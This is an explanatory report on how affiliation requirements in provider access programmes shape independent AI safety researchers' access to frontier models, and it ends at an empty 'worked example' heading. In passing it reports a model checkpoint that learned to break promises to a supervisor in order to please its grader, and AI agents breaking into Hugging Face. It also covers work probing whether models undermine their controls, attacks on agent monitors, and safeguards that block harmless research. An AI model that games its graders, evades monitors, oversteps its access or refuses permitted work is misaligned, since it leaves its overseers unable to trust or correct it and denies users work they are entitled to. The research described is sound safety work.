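# Institutional affiliation requirements and independent AI safety researchers' access to frontier models

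## Kinds of model access and kinds of researcher

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, built by a handful of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These providers keep most of their models closed, meaning customers can send text to a model and receive its replies but cannot download it. AI safety researchers study whether such models could help someone do serious harm, whether they deceive the people who use or train them, and whether providers can keep them under control. An ordinary account is enough for some of this work. The rest depends on what providers offer selected outsiders through access programmes, such as free use, a model with some safeguards removed, or early access to an unreleased model.

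Many access programmes have an affiliation requirement, meaning that applicants must belong to a university, company, nonprofit or other recognised organisation. Some safety researchers are independent. They have no employer or host institution for their research, and often fund it with a personal grant or savings. How much the requirement affects them depends on the kind of access they request and what the provider counts as an affiliation.

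### A ladder of access

The technical literature classifies access by how much of the model an outsider can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and often lets the researcher train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the model's internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents.

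The depth of access is a poor guide to what providers guard, though. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a 2024 forum post, defines a "helpful-only" model as one trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. Access to such a model counts as black-box because the researcher only queries it. Yet a participant in the discussion under *Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 LessWrong post, recalled that outsiders could once get the raw version of GPT-4, before its training as an assistant, by sending a message, while the labs kept their helpful-only models to themselves. The ladder below therefore ranks access by what a provider has to give away.

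| Rung | What the researcher gets | A safety question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid public interface | The released model with its safeguards on | Do the safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them? |
| 2. Free or subsidised credits | The same model, in quantities the researcher could not pay for | How differently does the model treat two groups of people? |
| 3. Reduced-safeguard access | The model with some of its blocks removed | What could the model do for a criminal who got past the safeguards? |
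| 4. Unreleased models | A model before its release, or one the public cannot buy | Is the model safe enough to release? |
| 5. Internals | Weights (the model's learned numbers), copies saved during training, documents, staff | When in training did a bad trait appear? |

Location is the main limit on the paid public interface. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* leaves out China, Russia and Iran, and under its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, even using a payment card from an unlisted country leads to a block. Anthropic also considers who controls a customer. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) objected to firms from restricted regions that reached its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Governments can also restrict this access. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think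 tank RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company suspended both models for all customers.

Providers also check identity for certain features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* both require an original government-issued document and exclude student cards and employee badges, so being affiliated with a university or employer does not help a researcher pass. For some products, OpenAI also requires business verification with registration papers, which is the closest thing to an affiliation requirement at this level of access.

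Much safety research needs only plain querying. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published work and interviewed researchers, and found that such access was enough for many evaluations of the time. Researchers testing a product's safeguards have to use the version that has them. This testing looks like an attack, and Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, warn that providers may suspend researchers' accounts for it.

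Harrington and Vermeulen also describe cost as an inequitable barrier, which credits lower. For some questions, more queries help more than deeper access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers that differed in how unequally they treated two groups, then trained auditing programs to estimate the gap in treatment from 4 to 100 queries. More queries and a larger auditing program improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's internals did. The classifiers took only five inputs each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a chatbot. More queries would probably still help, because the gap is a difference between two averages, and more samples give a more precise estimate of an average.

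Reduced-safeguard access is the lowest level of access that researchers cannot simply buy. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account monitoring that block or flag some uses of a model. When a model with its safeguards on fails to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the capability or the safeguards are hiding it, and may wrongly report that the capability is absent. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, therefore has signatories give evaluators, where appropriate, the model versions with the "fewest safety mitigations". But Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, to plan a cyberattack.

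Safeguards also hinder people who aren't trying to study dangerous capabilities. In the discussion under *Model access for third parties*, a strategy researcher at Forethought, a small research organisation, reported that Fable blocked work "reasonably often" in the first five days, even on harmless tasks such as reviewing documents. Another commenter reported that filters against cyberattacks had become a "huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. But someone else had used Fable for about two million tokens (word fragments) of work on the internals of small models without trouble, and the post's author doubted that safeguards would become a major obstacle. Even among established evaluators, access without safeguards varied. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave a version without the usual blocks to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Apollo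 Research, which tests models for covert pursuit of their own goals, had no version of Fable without the filters on AI research.

Access to unreleased models lets an outsider's findings affect the decision to release, but evaluators usually have little time. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but seldom have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer window causes delay, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to it.

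Since 2026, this level of access has also included models that were not on general sale. In late June, *Model access for third parties* noted that the public could not buy the strongest internal models. Anthropic had given Mythos to a chosen group through Project Glasswing, and a participant in the discussion noted that the group consisted of organisations with critical software to defend. A safety research group would therefore not have gained access by improving its security.

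METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a test just before release would miss any earlier misbehavior, whether during training or while the company's own staff were using the model. An outsider needs access to internals to detect such problems.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is an example of research that required access to a model's training checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts, teaches the model to please the grader even against its developers' wishes. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents.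 In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a task that tempted the model to break a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had become far more sensitive to the grader's preferences as training went on, which a customer of the released o3 could not have found out with access only to the final model.

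Researchers need access to the company as well as the model to answer some questions. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for evaluators who work inside a provider's offices with roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Querying the model from outside the company would not show whether those monitors work.

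Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect, partly solve the access problem. Goyal and colleagues studied lie detection on four of them and found that access to even one hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the model's computation, was crucial. Højmark and colleagues also ran their method on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. An independent researcher with enough computing power could repeat that part without asking permission, but could not study the history of o3's training this way.

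### Four kinds of applicant

Providers have no common standard for deciding who gets higher levels of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, found no agreed meaning of "sufficient access" even for professional evaluators. Applicants fall roughly into four groups.

University staff and students belong to an institution that outsiders recognise immediately, and it usually has an office that can sign contracts. Most of them also work on things other than AI safety, and a student's supervisor may be the only other person who knows about the student's project.

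Employees of established evaluation organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and the cybersecurity specialist Irregular, test models as their job. Organisations of this kind already have working relationships with the providers, and they received most of the outside access to unreleased models and model internals described above.

Staff of small nonprofits have an employer, but a provider's reviewer has often never heard of it. One commenter under *Model access for third parties*, whose team was negotiating for computing power, asked, "How can we be seen as a trustworthy organisation?" and wondered whether outside groups should pay for SOC 2 certification, a formal audit of security practices.

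Independent researchers on grants or savings have no organisation to certify. They may have left a university or laboratory the month before, or be between fellowships, so a person can move between groups without a change in skill or conduct.

Definitions written for other purposes already separate these groups. Harrington and Vermeulen count anyone outside the developer as an external researcher if they work not for profit or on a recognised public-interest mission. They note that the EU's copyright directive defines researchers by affiliation to a research organisation, meaning a university, an institute or another body whose primary goal is research, or teaching that involves research. They add that this can exclude staff of organisations that also do advocacy. The directive's definition also excludes anyone without an organisation. Hurel and colleagues include independent researchers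 in the scope of their framework, but their glossary defines a third-party evaluation as the work of "an organisation distinct from the model's developer".

### What "affiliation" can mean

Applicants and providers use one word for ties of very different strength.

Employment is usually the strongest form of affiliation. An employer knows who the person is, pays them, can discipline or dismiss them, and may have signed an agreement with the provider that covers its staff. Enrolment shows that a university admitted a student and can hold them to its rules, but it is weak evidence that anyone there has looked at the project. A visiting title shows that a department agreed to be associated with the researcher, often without paying them, and supervision ranges from weekly meetings to none.

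Some independent researchers hold a grant through a sponsor, typically a registered charity that receives the money and accounts for it. This proves that a legal body is responsible for the budget, but not that anyone monitors how the researcher uses a model. An institutional email address is the weakest evidence, because it proves only that whoever runs the domain once gave this person a mailbox. The mailbox can stay open after the job or degree ends, and people who do hold a post sometimes write from a private address.

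Jacob Charnock, lead author of the model access paper *Expanding External Access*, listed his affiliation in January 2026 as ERA Cambridge, which runs research fellowships. By September he had written *Embedded Assessments* as a seasonal fellow at GovAI, a policy research organisation. Both papers list the same private email address. A reviewer of access applications who required an institutional address might have rejected him both times.

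OpenAI may ask for proof that the person completing its business check is authorised to do so. A doctoral student can belong to a university without having the authority to sign for it.

These differences hardly matter on the paid public interface, where a provider that checks anything mostly wants a passport and a valid payment card. An affiliation requirement for credits costs the excluded researcher money, and a personal grant can make up some of it. But private customers cannot buy reduced-safeguard access, unreleased models or access to internals, so a researcher whom the provider rejects for lacking an affiliation cannot do the study at all unless an open-weight model will serve. For these kinds of access, affiliation is an easily observed proxy for whether the researcher can be trusted with what they are given, which is hard to observe. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends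 on how good the proxy is, and an employment contract and an old university email account are unlikely to be equally good.

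## What the published rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic publish terms for the programmes that researchers can apply to, most of which give out free credits or accounts. There is seldom an application process for access to unreleased models or model internals. The company chooses which organisations get access, and since mid-2026 the US government has had a say in some of those choices. The table lists the main programmes by level of access, with terms as of late November 2026.

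| Rung | Programme | Who can take part | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Credits | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | People with an "active affiliation" to an academic or other research organisation; nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in credits for 12 months |
| 2. Credits | Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on AI safety and alignment; no affiliation condition | Usually $1,000 in credits |
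| 2. Free accounts | ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Research faculty and postdocs at eligible institutions, with a recent publication | Three ChatGPT Plus accounts for up to 12 months |
| 3. Reduced safeguards | Anthropic's exemption from its Usage Policy | Close collaborators of an Anthropic employee, who must start the request | An account labelled as exempt |
| 4. Unreleased or restricted models | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak | Organisations on a partner list | Models with strong cybersecurity skills |
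| 5. Internals (usage data only) | OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | Economists, including those with an "independent affiliation" | Approved use of OpenAI's data |
| 5. Internals | OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four organisations that OpenAI chose | Some internal models, training records and staff |

### Credits for safety research

OpenAI has the clearest affiliation requirement. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to have an "active affiliation" with an academic institution or another research organisation. Nonprofits also qualify, as long as they use the credits for research and not for office operations. OpenAI checks that both the applicant and the institution are legitimate to guard against fraud.

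It doesn't define "other research organization". A fellowship programme, a two-person nonprofit or the charity that administers someone's grant might count, but an applicant can't tell in advance.

The affiliation requirement fits poorly with the programme's stated aim. OpenAI is "especially interested" in researchers with limited financial and institutional resources. On the application site, it also encourages early-stage researchers to apply, and the programme description there doesn't mention affiliation. The aim and the rule are compatible if OpenAI has in mind, for example, a doctoral student at a university with no computing budget. But the rule excludes researchers with no institution, who have the fewest institutional resources.

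OpenAI issues credits to the account and affiliation in the approved application, and a researcher who changes university has to apply again. This could be a bigger problem for someone on a short fellowship than for a professor. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive, so a researcher who just misses a review can wait more than four months. A three-month fellowship and its affiliation would have ended by then.

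Anthropic runs a similar programme that does not require an institutional affiliation, so on paper an independent researcher applies on the same terms as a professor. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* asks applicants for details of their team and their topic, which must be safety or alignment work that Anthropic considers high priority. The usual award is $1,000, with more in rare cases, and Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month.

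Practice may differ from the published rules. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It reserves the right to reject any of them for any reason, and it doesn't explain rejections or reply to rejected applicants. Reviewers with that many applications to read may well favour people from universities they have heard of. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens without figures on who receives the credits.

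OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes cover only publicly available models, and both companies hold recipients to their ordinary usage policies. This is especially awkward for OpenAI's programme, because its suggested topics include how people could misuse the company's models and what kinds of "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would help. A researcher whose account OpenAI suspends for such work can appeal. Anthropic can exempt close collaborators of its staff.

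The most that an excluded researcher loses here is therefore about $1,000 per application.

### Free accounts for academics

OpenAI's larger programme is stricter about institutions. OpenAI launched it in July 2026 and promised, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, free access for 100,000 researchers by the end of 2027. The programme was open only to researchers at colleges and universities that OpenAI had selected, which had to be recognised, degree-granting and highly active in research. Applicants had to verify their affiliation, and each could invite up to four collaborators from the same institution, who also had to verify theirs.

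The check was partly automatic. Applicants had to sign in with their university email and confirm their affiliation through SheerID, an online verification service, according to the University of Oklahoma's letter to staff, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). They also had to supply a paper from the past three years on one of three preprint servers. Students could join if a colleague invited them but could not apply themselves.

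Meeting all these conditions did not guarantee a place. According to the same letter, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications by late August, representing up to 65,000 accounts. It planned to fill the first 10,000 accounts by lottery. If every applicant was eligible and wanted all five accounts, roughly 15% would have won.

Under OpenAI's current terms, in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a successful applicant gets three accounts instead of five, on the Plus plan. At the launch, Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* had put the value of each account close to that of the $200-a-month Pro plan. Collaborators may now come from a different academic institution. But applicants must still be research faculty or postdocs at an eligible institution, and must use the exact institutional email address from their application. They must also work in one of seven fields,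 all in science, mathematics or engineering, so a computer scientist who studies AI safety could qualify, but a philosopher or legal scholar who studies it could not, even at an eligible university.

Excluding independent researchers from this programme probably does little harm to safety research. As Axios pointed out, OpenAI aimed it at scientists who use AI as a tool rather than people who study AI itself, and it doesn't provide the model weights and training data that people who study AI mainly ask for.

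OpenAI also runs a programme without this requirement. Its Economic Research Exchange lets outside economists propose studies that use the company's own data, such as records of how people use ChatGPT. The application form asks for a "University, research organization, company, or independent affiliation". OpenAI judges applicants on a proposal of up to three pages, and may also interview them and give a technical screening to whoever would do the hands-on analysis. The form doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever accepted an independent economist. Still, usage data is more sensitive than $1,000 of credits, and OpenAI handles access to it by testing the person's skill and keeping control of the data, whereas it asks applicants to the credit programme for an employer.

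### How common the filter is

Only one study, *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), has counted such rules systematically. Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met four conditions. Each programme had to offer frontier models or computing power for AI, and name academic or nonprofit researchers as eligible or as intended users. It also had to make its terms available to anyone without a login, a confidentiality agreement or a sales call, and be taking applications or have another round coming. These conditions excluded two general cloud-credit schemes and three programmes whose deadlines had passed. Of the ten, OpenAI and Anthropic ran six, a US public agency ran one, and universities or a university consortium ran three.

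Lavinda then wrote a codebook of ten questions, tried it on three programmes, revised it once and froze it. All ten programmes were coded in two independent model-assisted passes. In both, the same five programmes were coded as having a hard filter on the type of institution, and the other five as having none.

These results don't show that half of all access programmes are open to independent researchers. The question was about the type of institution, so a programme that accepts applicants from any employer could count as unfiltered and still reject someone without one. Lavinda also looked only at programmes that name academic or nonprofit researchers, so institutional rules were more likely to turn up. Many of the ten programmes support science in general, and only a couple have much to do with AI safety.

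The sample is also small and mostly American, and providers' private practices may differ from their public terms. The perfect agreement between the two passes is less reassuring than agreement between two people would be, because AI models can make the same mistakes. A shared error seems unlikely on a question this simple, though.

Both passes found only three hidden prerequisites across the ten programmes, though Lavinda had expected many. A hidden prerequisite is a step that a programme requires but doesn't list as a condition, and that a researcher can't complete alone. Nine of the ten programmes stated at least one condition openly. So an independent researcher can usually find out before applying that a programme is closed to them, although a phrase like "other research organization" leaves some doubt.

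The terms were much vaguer about what happens after an award. Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used what they received. For eight programmes in one pass and nine in the other, Lavinda could not establish from the public terms that a recipient could start the intended work without further action by their institution. These counts include programmes with unclear terms as well as those confirmed to require further action, and the two passes often disagreed about individual programmes, so they are better evidence of vague terms than of actual obstacles.

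Lavinda also followed one award as its recipient. The award was a free workspace with 25 accounts for a scientific team at a US university. Under the university's policy, staff had to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked the university whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or otherwise unrestricted scientific information, and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later, nobody had sent a decision, a request for documents or the name of anyone responsible. The university had still not replied when the study was published.

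One participant's account shows that the institution whose name helps a researcher get access can then delay the researcher's use of it, though a single case can't show how often this happens. An independent researcher with a personal account doesn't have to wait for an IT department.

### Unreleased models go to organisations

Lavinda's conditions excluded any programme that discloses its terms only under a confidentiality agreement or through a sales contact, which rules out most arrangements at the higher levels of access. Providers rarely invite applications at those levels. Anthropic reserves its nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". OpenAI works with outside organisations that specialise in particular risks to test its models before release. For GPT-5, these risks included deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work.

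In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test the company's next frontier models before release. Applicants could propose new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of how a model might cause serious harm. The announcement set no affiliation condition. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

The best-known programmes of 2026 work by partner list. OpenAI ran one called Daybreak for its cybersecurity model, much like Anthropic's Project Glasswing for Mythos. (Both companies also have verification schemes for individual security professionals, with rules of their own.)

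In June 2026 the US government took over part of the decision about who could use Anthropic's models. Its order had led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and two weeks later Fortune (2026) reported that the company had won approval to restore some access. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he would permit "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An unnamed source in GDN Online's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use* said the list included more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them among the largest US firms. DW noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations or on what grounds. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported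 that foreign governments, foreign companies and ordinary customers did not know when they would get access.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, but the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In mid-July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the arrangement would continue and that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. It relied on CNBC, which cited two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. This denial is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic a month earlier. Even if the lists are formally voluntary, a company that has just had two models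 blocked has good reason to clear its next list with the government.

Independent researchers have no way to enter such a process. It has no form for explaining a project and no published criteria to meet, and there is no sign that the companies or the government considered individuals.

Official standing doesn't guarantee access either, because even a government tester depends on the provider's agreement. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up to test such systems, would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The refusals were not permanent, since in December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

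### The embedded assessors

The deepest access any provider has offered outsiders is the embedded assessment, like the one METR carried out at Anthropic in March 2026. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to host them and give them "employee-like access".

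Charnock and colleagues spelled out what such a promise should mean. Evaluators would see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see, and the company could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would share with them. The work would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations. They are all established groups, and each has a limited task:

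- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out, they are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
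- Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which is available only inside OpenAI. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. In return, it can report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused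 and how that affected its conclusions. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. At this level, it doesn't rely on the organisation's reputation alone, and it could in principle apply the same checks to someone without an employer.

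Critics said that even these organisations got less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak knew such arrangements first-hand because he had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, though he may also have a grievance about being fired.

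OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad the assessments were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to host them, but agreed they did not meet Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

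The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Transluce, which accepted the terms and has good reason to maintain its relationship with OpenAI, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It is less clear whether the access is enough for a useful assessment, because none of the four has finished. Apollo has already raised doubts about its own part. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. That could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them if they did.

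## Why a provider would ask for an institution

Providers seldom explain why they want an applicant to have an institution, apart from OpenAI's concern about fraud in its credit programme. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) called access decisions at frontier companies ad hoc and opaque. They pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework of the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding who is trusted. Fuller reasons appear in the contracts that OpenAI asks institutions to sign and in proposals for controlling access to biological AI tools, which someone could misuse to design a pathogen.

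These sources contain two arguments for requiring an institution. The selection argument is that people with an institution are less likely to misuse a model, so requiring one lets in fewer dangerous people. The accountability argument is that an institution can answer for misuse, which makes its members more careful. The difference matters a great deal to independent researchers, because ten years of careful published work is good evidence that a researcher is unlikely to misuse a model, but it doesn't give the provider anyone else to call, sue or cut off if something goes wrong.

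### Choosing safer people

In *Know Your Scientist*, a paper on AI tools that design proteins, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make the fullest case for relying on institutions. A filter can compare a new design with known pathogens, but nobody can reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein is dangerous, so filters miss new threats. Feldman and colleagues argue that when a provider can't judge the output, it should vet the user, much as banks check a customer's identity before opening an account and then watch for suspicious transactions.

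Under this proposal, researchers would apply to their own institution instead of to the provider. The institution would confirm who they are, examine the planned use and vouch for both, and the provider would keep a list of institutions it trusts to do this. Universities and laboratories already hire, train and supervise researchers, so they should know more about them than a provider can learn from a form. The provider would accept fewer institutions for more dangerous models.

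This is a good argument for endorsement, but a weaker one for affiliation. A university that has read and endorsed a proposal gives the provider new information, while a university email address is little evidence of how its holder would use a model without safeguards. OpenAI separates the two for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences research model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, joining an organisation's workspace does not automatically give someone access to the model, which is limited to approved users.

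Part of the biological case also applies poorly to AI safety. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside institutions to have the most dangerous design tools, because a designed protein has little practical use until someone tests it in a laboratory. General-purpose language models, they note, have legitimate uses for many people. Someone studying how a language model deceives its users can often finish the work at home.

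Feldman and colleagues would let independent researchers gain access through a sponsoring institution, which would vet and oversee them and risk its own reputation if they misbehaved. They add that a refusal to sponsor someone would itself be a sign of risk. That seems doubtful, because an institution gains little from sponsoring a stranger's project and would share the blame for any misuse, so it has reason to refuse even a safe researcher.

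Carter and Butchello (2026) give affiliation a smaller role in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They drew on interviews and a workshop with specialists to sort tools into four levels of risk. Anyone may access the least risky tools. To download a tool at the second level, a user needs a link to an institution or a relevant group, which an institutional email address can help show. At the third level, the developer should also verify the user's identity more rigorously, for example with a government document or a video call, and look for publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. At the top level, the developer should check plans for a specific project. Users who only query a tool through the developer's servers face the checks of the level below, because the developer can monitor their use.

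So affiliation is enough evidence only for tools that are not very dangerous, and developers would need other evidence where a mistake matters most. Carter and Butchello also warn that measures of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-resourced institutions.

### Someone to answer afterwards

The accountability argument is clearest in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which combines an application form with a contract. The programme gives approved organisations access to OpenAI's mainline models for biological work. The applicant must have authority to sign for the organisation. The contract calls for channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if outsiders bring claims over a use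 that broke the terms.

An independent researcher couldn't honestly promise all of this. Some of the suggested controls against insiders, such as dividing sensitive duties, need at least two people. A researcher could sign the indemnity, but it would be worth only what they could pay, and a two-person nonprofit would have much the same problem. But OpenAI is willing to do without the money in some cases, since it exempts government bodies that the law bars from giving an indemnity, which may include some state universities.

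An individual can give other assurances without an organisation. They can sign a confidentiality agreement and show how they protect their computer. Bucknall and Trager suggested that providers could build trust through such agreements and evidence of adequate security, with a board independent of the provider's own research deciding each case.

Institutions may also deter misuse because they have more to lose. Feldman and colleagues would let a provider cut off a whole institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users, and would have providers share lists of those they have excluded. A professor who could lose access because of a colleague's student has a reason to ask what the student is doing. But the threat has to be believable, and a provider may hesitate to cut off a large university with thousands of paying users. Cutting off a small laboratory would be much easier. A shared list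 would also work on individuals if each platform checked identities. An independent researcher whose career depends on access might fear being listed more than a tenured professor would.

Accountability helps least with the worst harms. It can discourage carelessness, and an indemnity can cover the cost of a lawsuit, but an indemnity would do little to repair the damage from a pandemic. Accountability also doesn't deter people who don't expect to be caught or don't care. Feldman and colleagues accept that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that a real employee could slowly learn something dangerous while doing legitimate work. They also concede that an institution can see little of what its members do with a model on someone else's servers.

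### What affiliation delivers

The two arguments rely on several services that an institution may perform. The table shows which of these a provider gets from affiliation alone and which require more active involvement. Here, a host organisation is a body that lends an independent researcher its name, supervision or legal standing.

| Service | Does affiliation alone deliver it? | What else could? |
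|---|---|---|
| Confirming identity | Partly; an email account can be borrowed or out of date | A government document and a video call |
| Signing and honouring a contract | No; someone with authority must sign, and someone must enforce it | A contract with the individual, or with a host organisation |
| Carrying liability | No; the institution must accept it and be able to pay | Insurance, or a host organisation with money |
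| Ethics review | No; a board must have the project within its remit | An outside review panel |
| Secure computers | No; the work must run on machines that the institution manages | A secure workspace run by the provider |
| Discipline | No; it takes an employer or university that is watching | Suspension, a shared exclusion list, loss of a grant |
| Saving review time | Yes | Automated identity checks, references, a lottery |

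Affiliation alone saves only review time. The other services mostly depend on an employer, or sometimes a university, taking an active part in the project.

OpenAI checks identity itself rather than relying on the organisation. In *Request access*, the form for GPT-Rosalind, it asks institutions for much the same governance as in the biology programme, then requires a government ID check for the person who submits the form. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders early access to powerful AI, likewise combines checks on an organisation's legal status and security with background checks on specific staff. It adds that access could require regular revalidation, which would identify people who have left.

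Ethics review is often less relevant than it sounds. University ethics boards mainly protect human participants, and biosafety committees oversee work with hazardous organisms. A project that tries to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards may involve neither, so it could go ahead at a good university without any board reviewing it.

Computer security depends as much on the provider as on the researcher's employer. Hurel and colleagues list controls for seven kinds of risk, from model theft to accounts that stay open too long, and in every case make the developer responsible for the technical ones. These include workspaces that block users from exporting the model, physical security keys and passwords that expire automatically. None of them requires the user to have an employer. For the riskiest models, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests secured terminals in controlled facilities, where the security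 of the researcher's own laptop would hardly matter.

Review time is a more practical reason. Anthropic can receive 2,000 applications in a week. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to review them. Software can check an email domain almost instantly. Organisations can also reduce the number of applications. Anthropic advises research programmes with many members to apply once, for a single account, and divide the credits themselves.

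For credits, an affiliation requirement may be a sensible way to save work, because the award is small and a fraudster gets only free use of a model that anyone can pay to use. Denying someone access to a model's internals to save a few hours of reading is much harder to justify.

### A worked example

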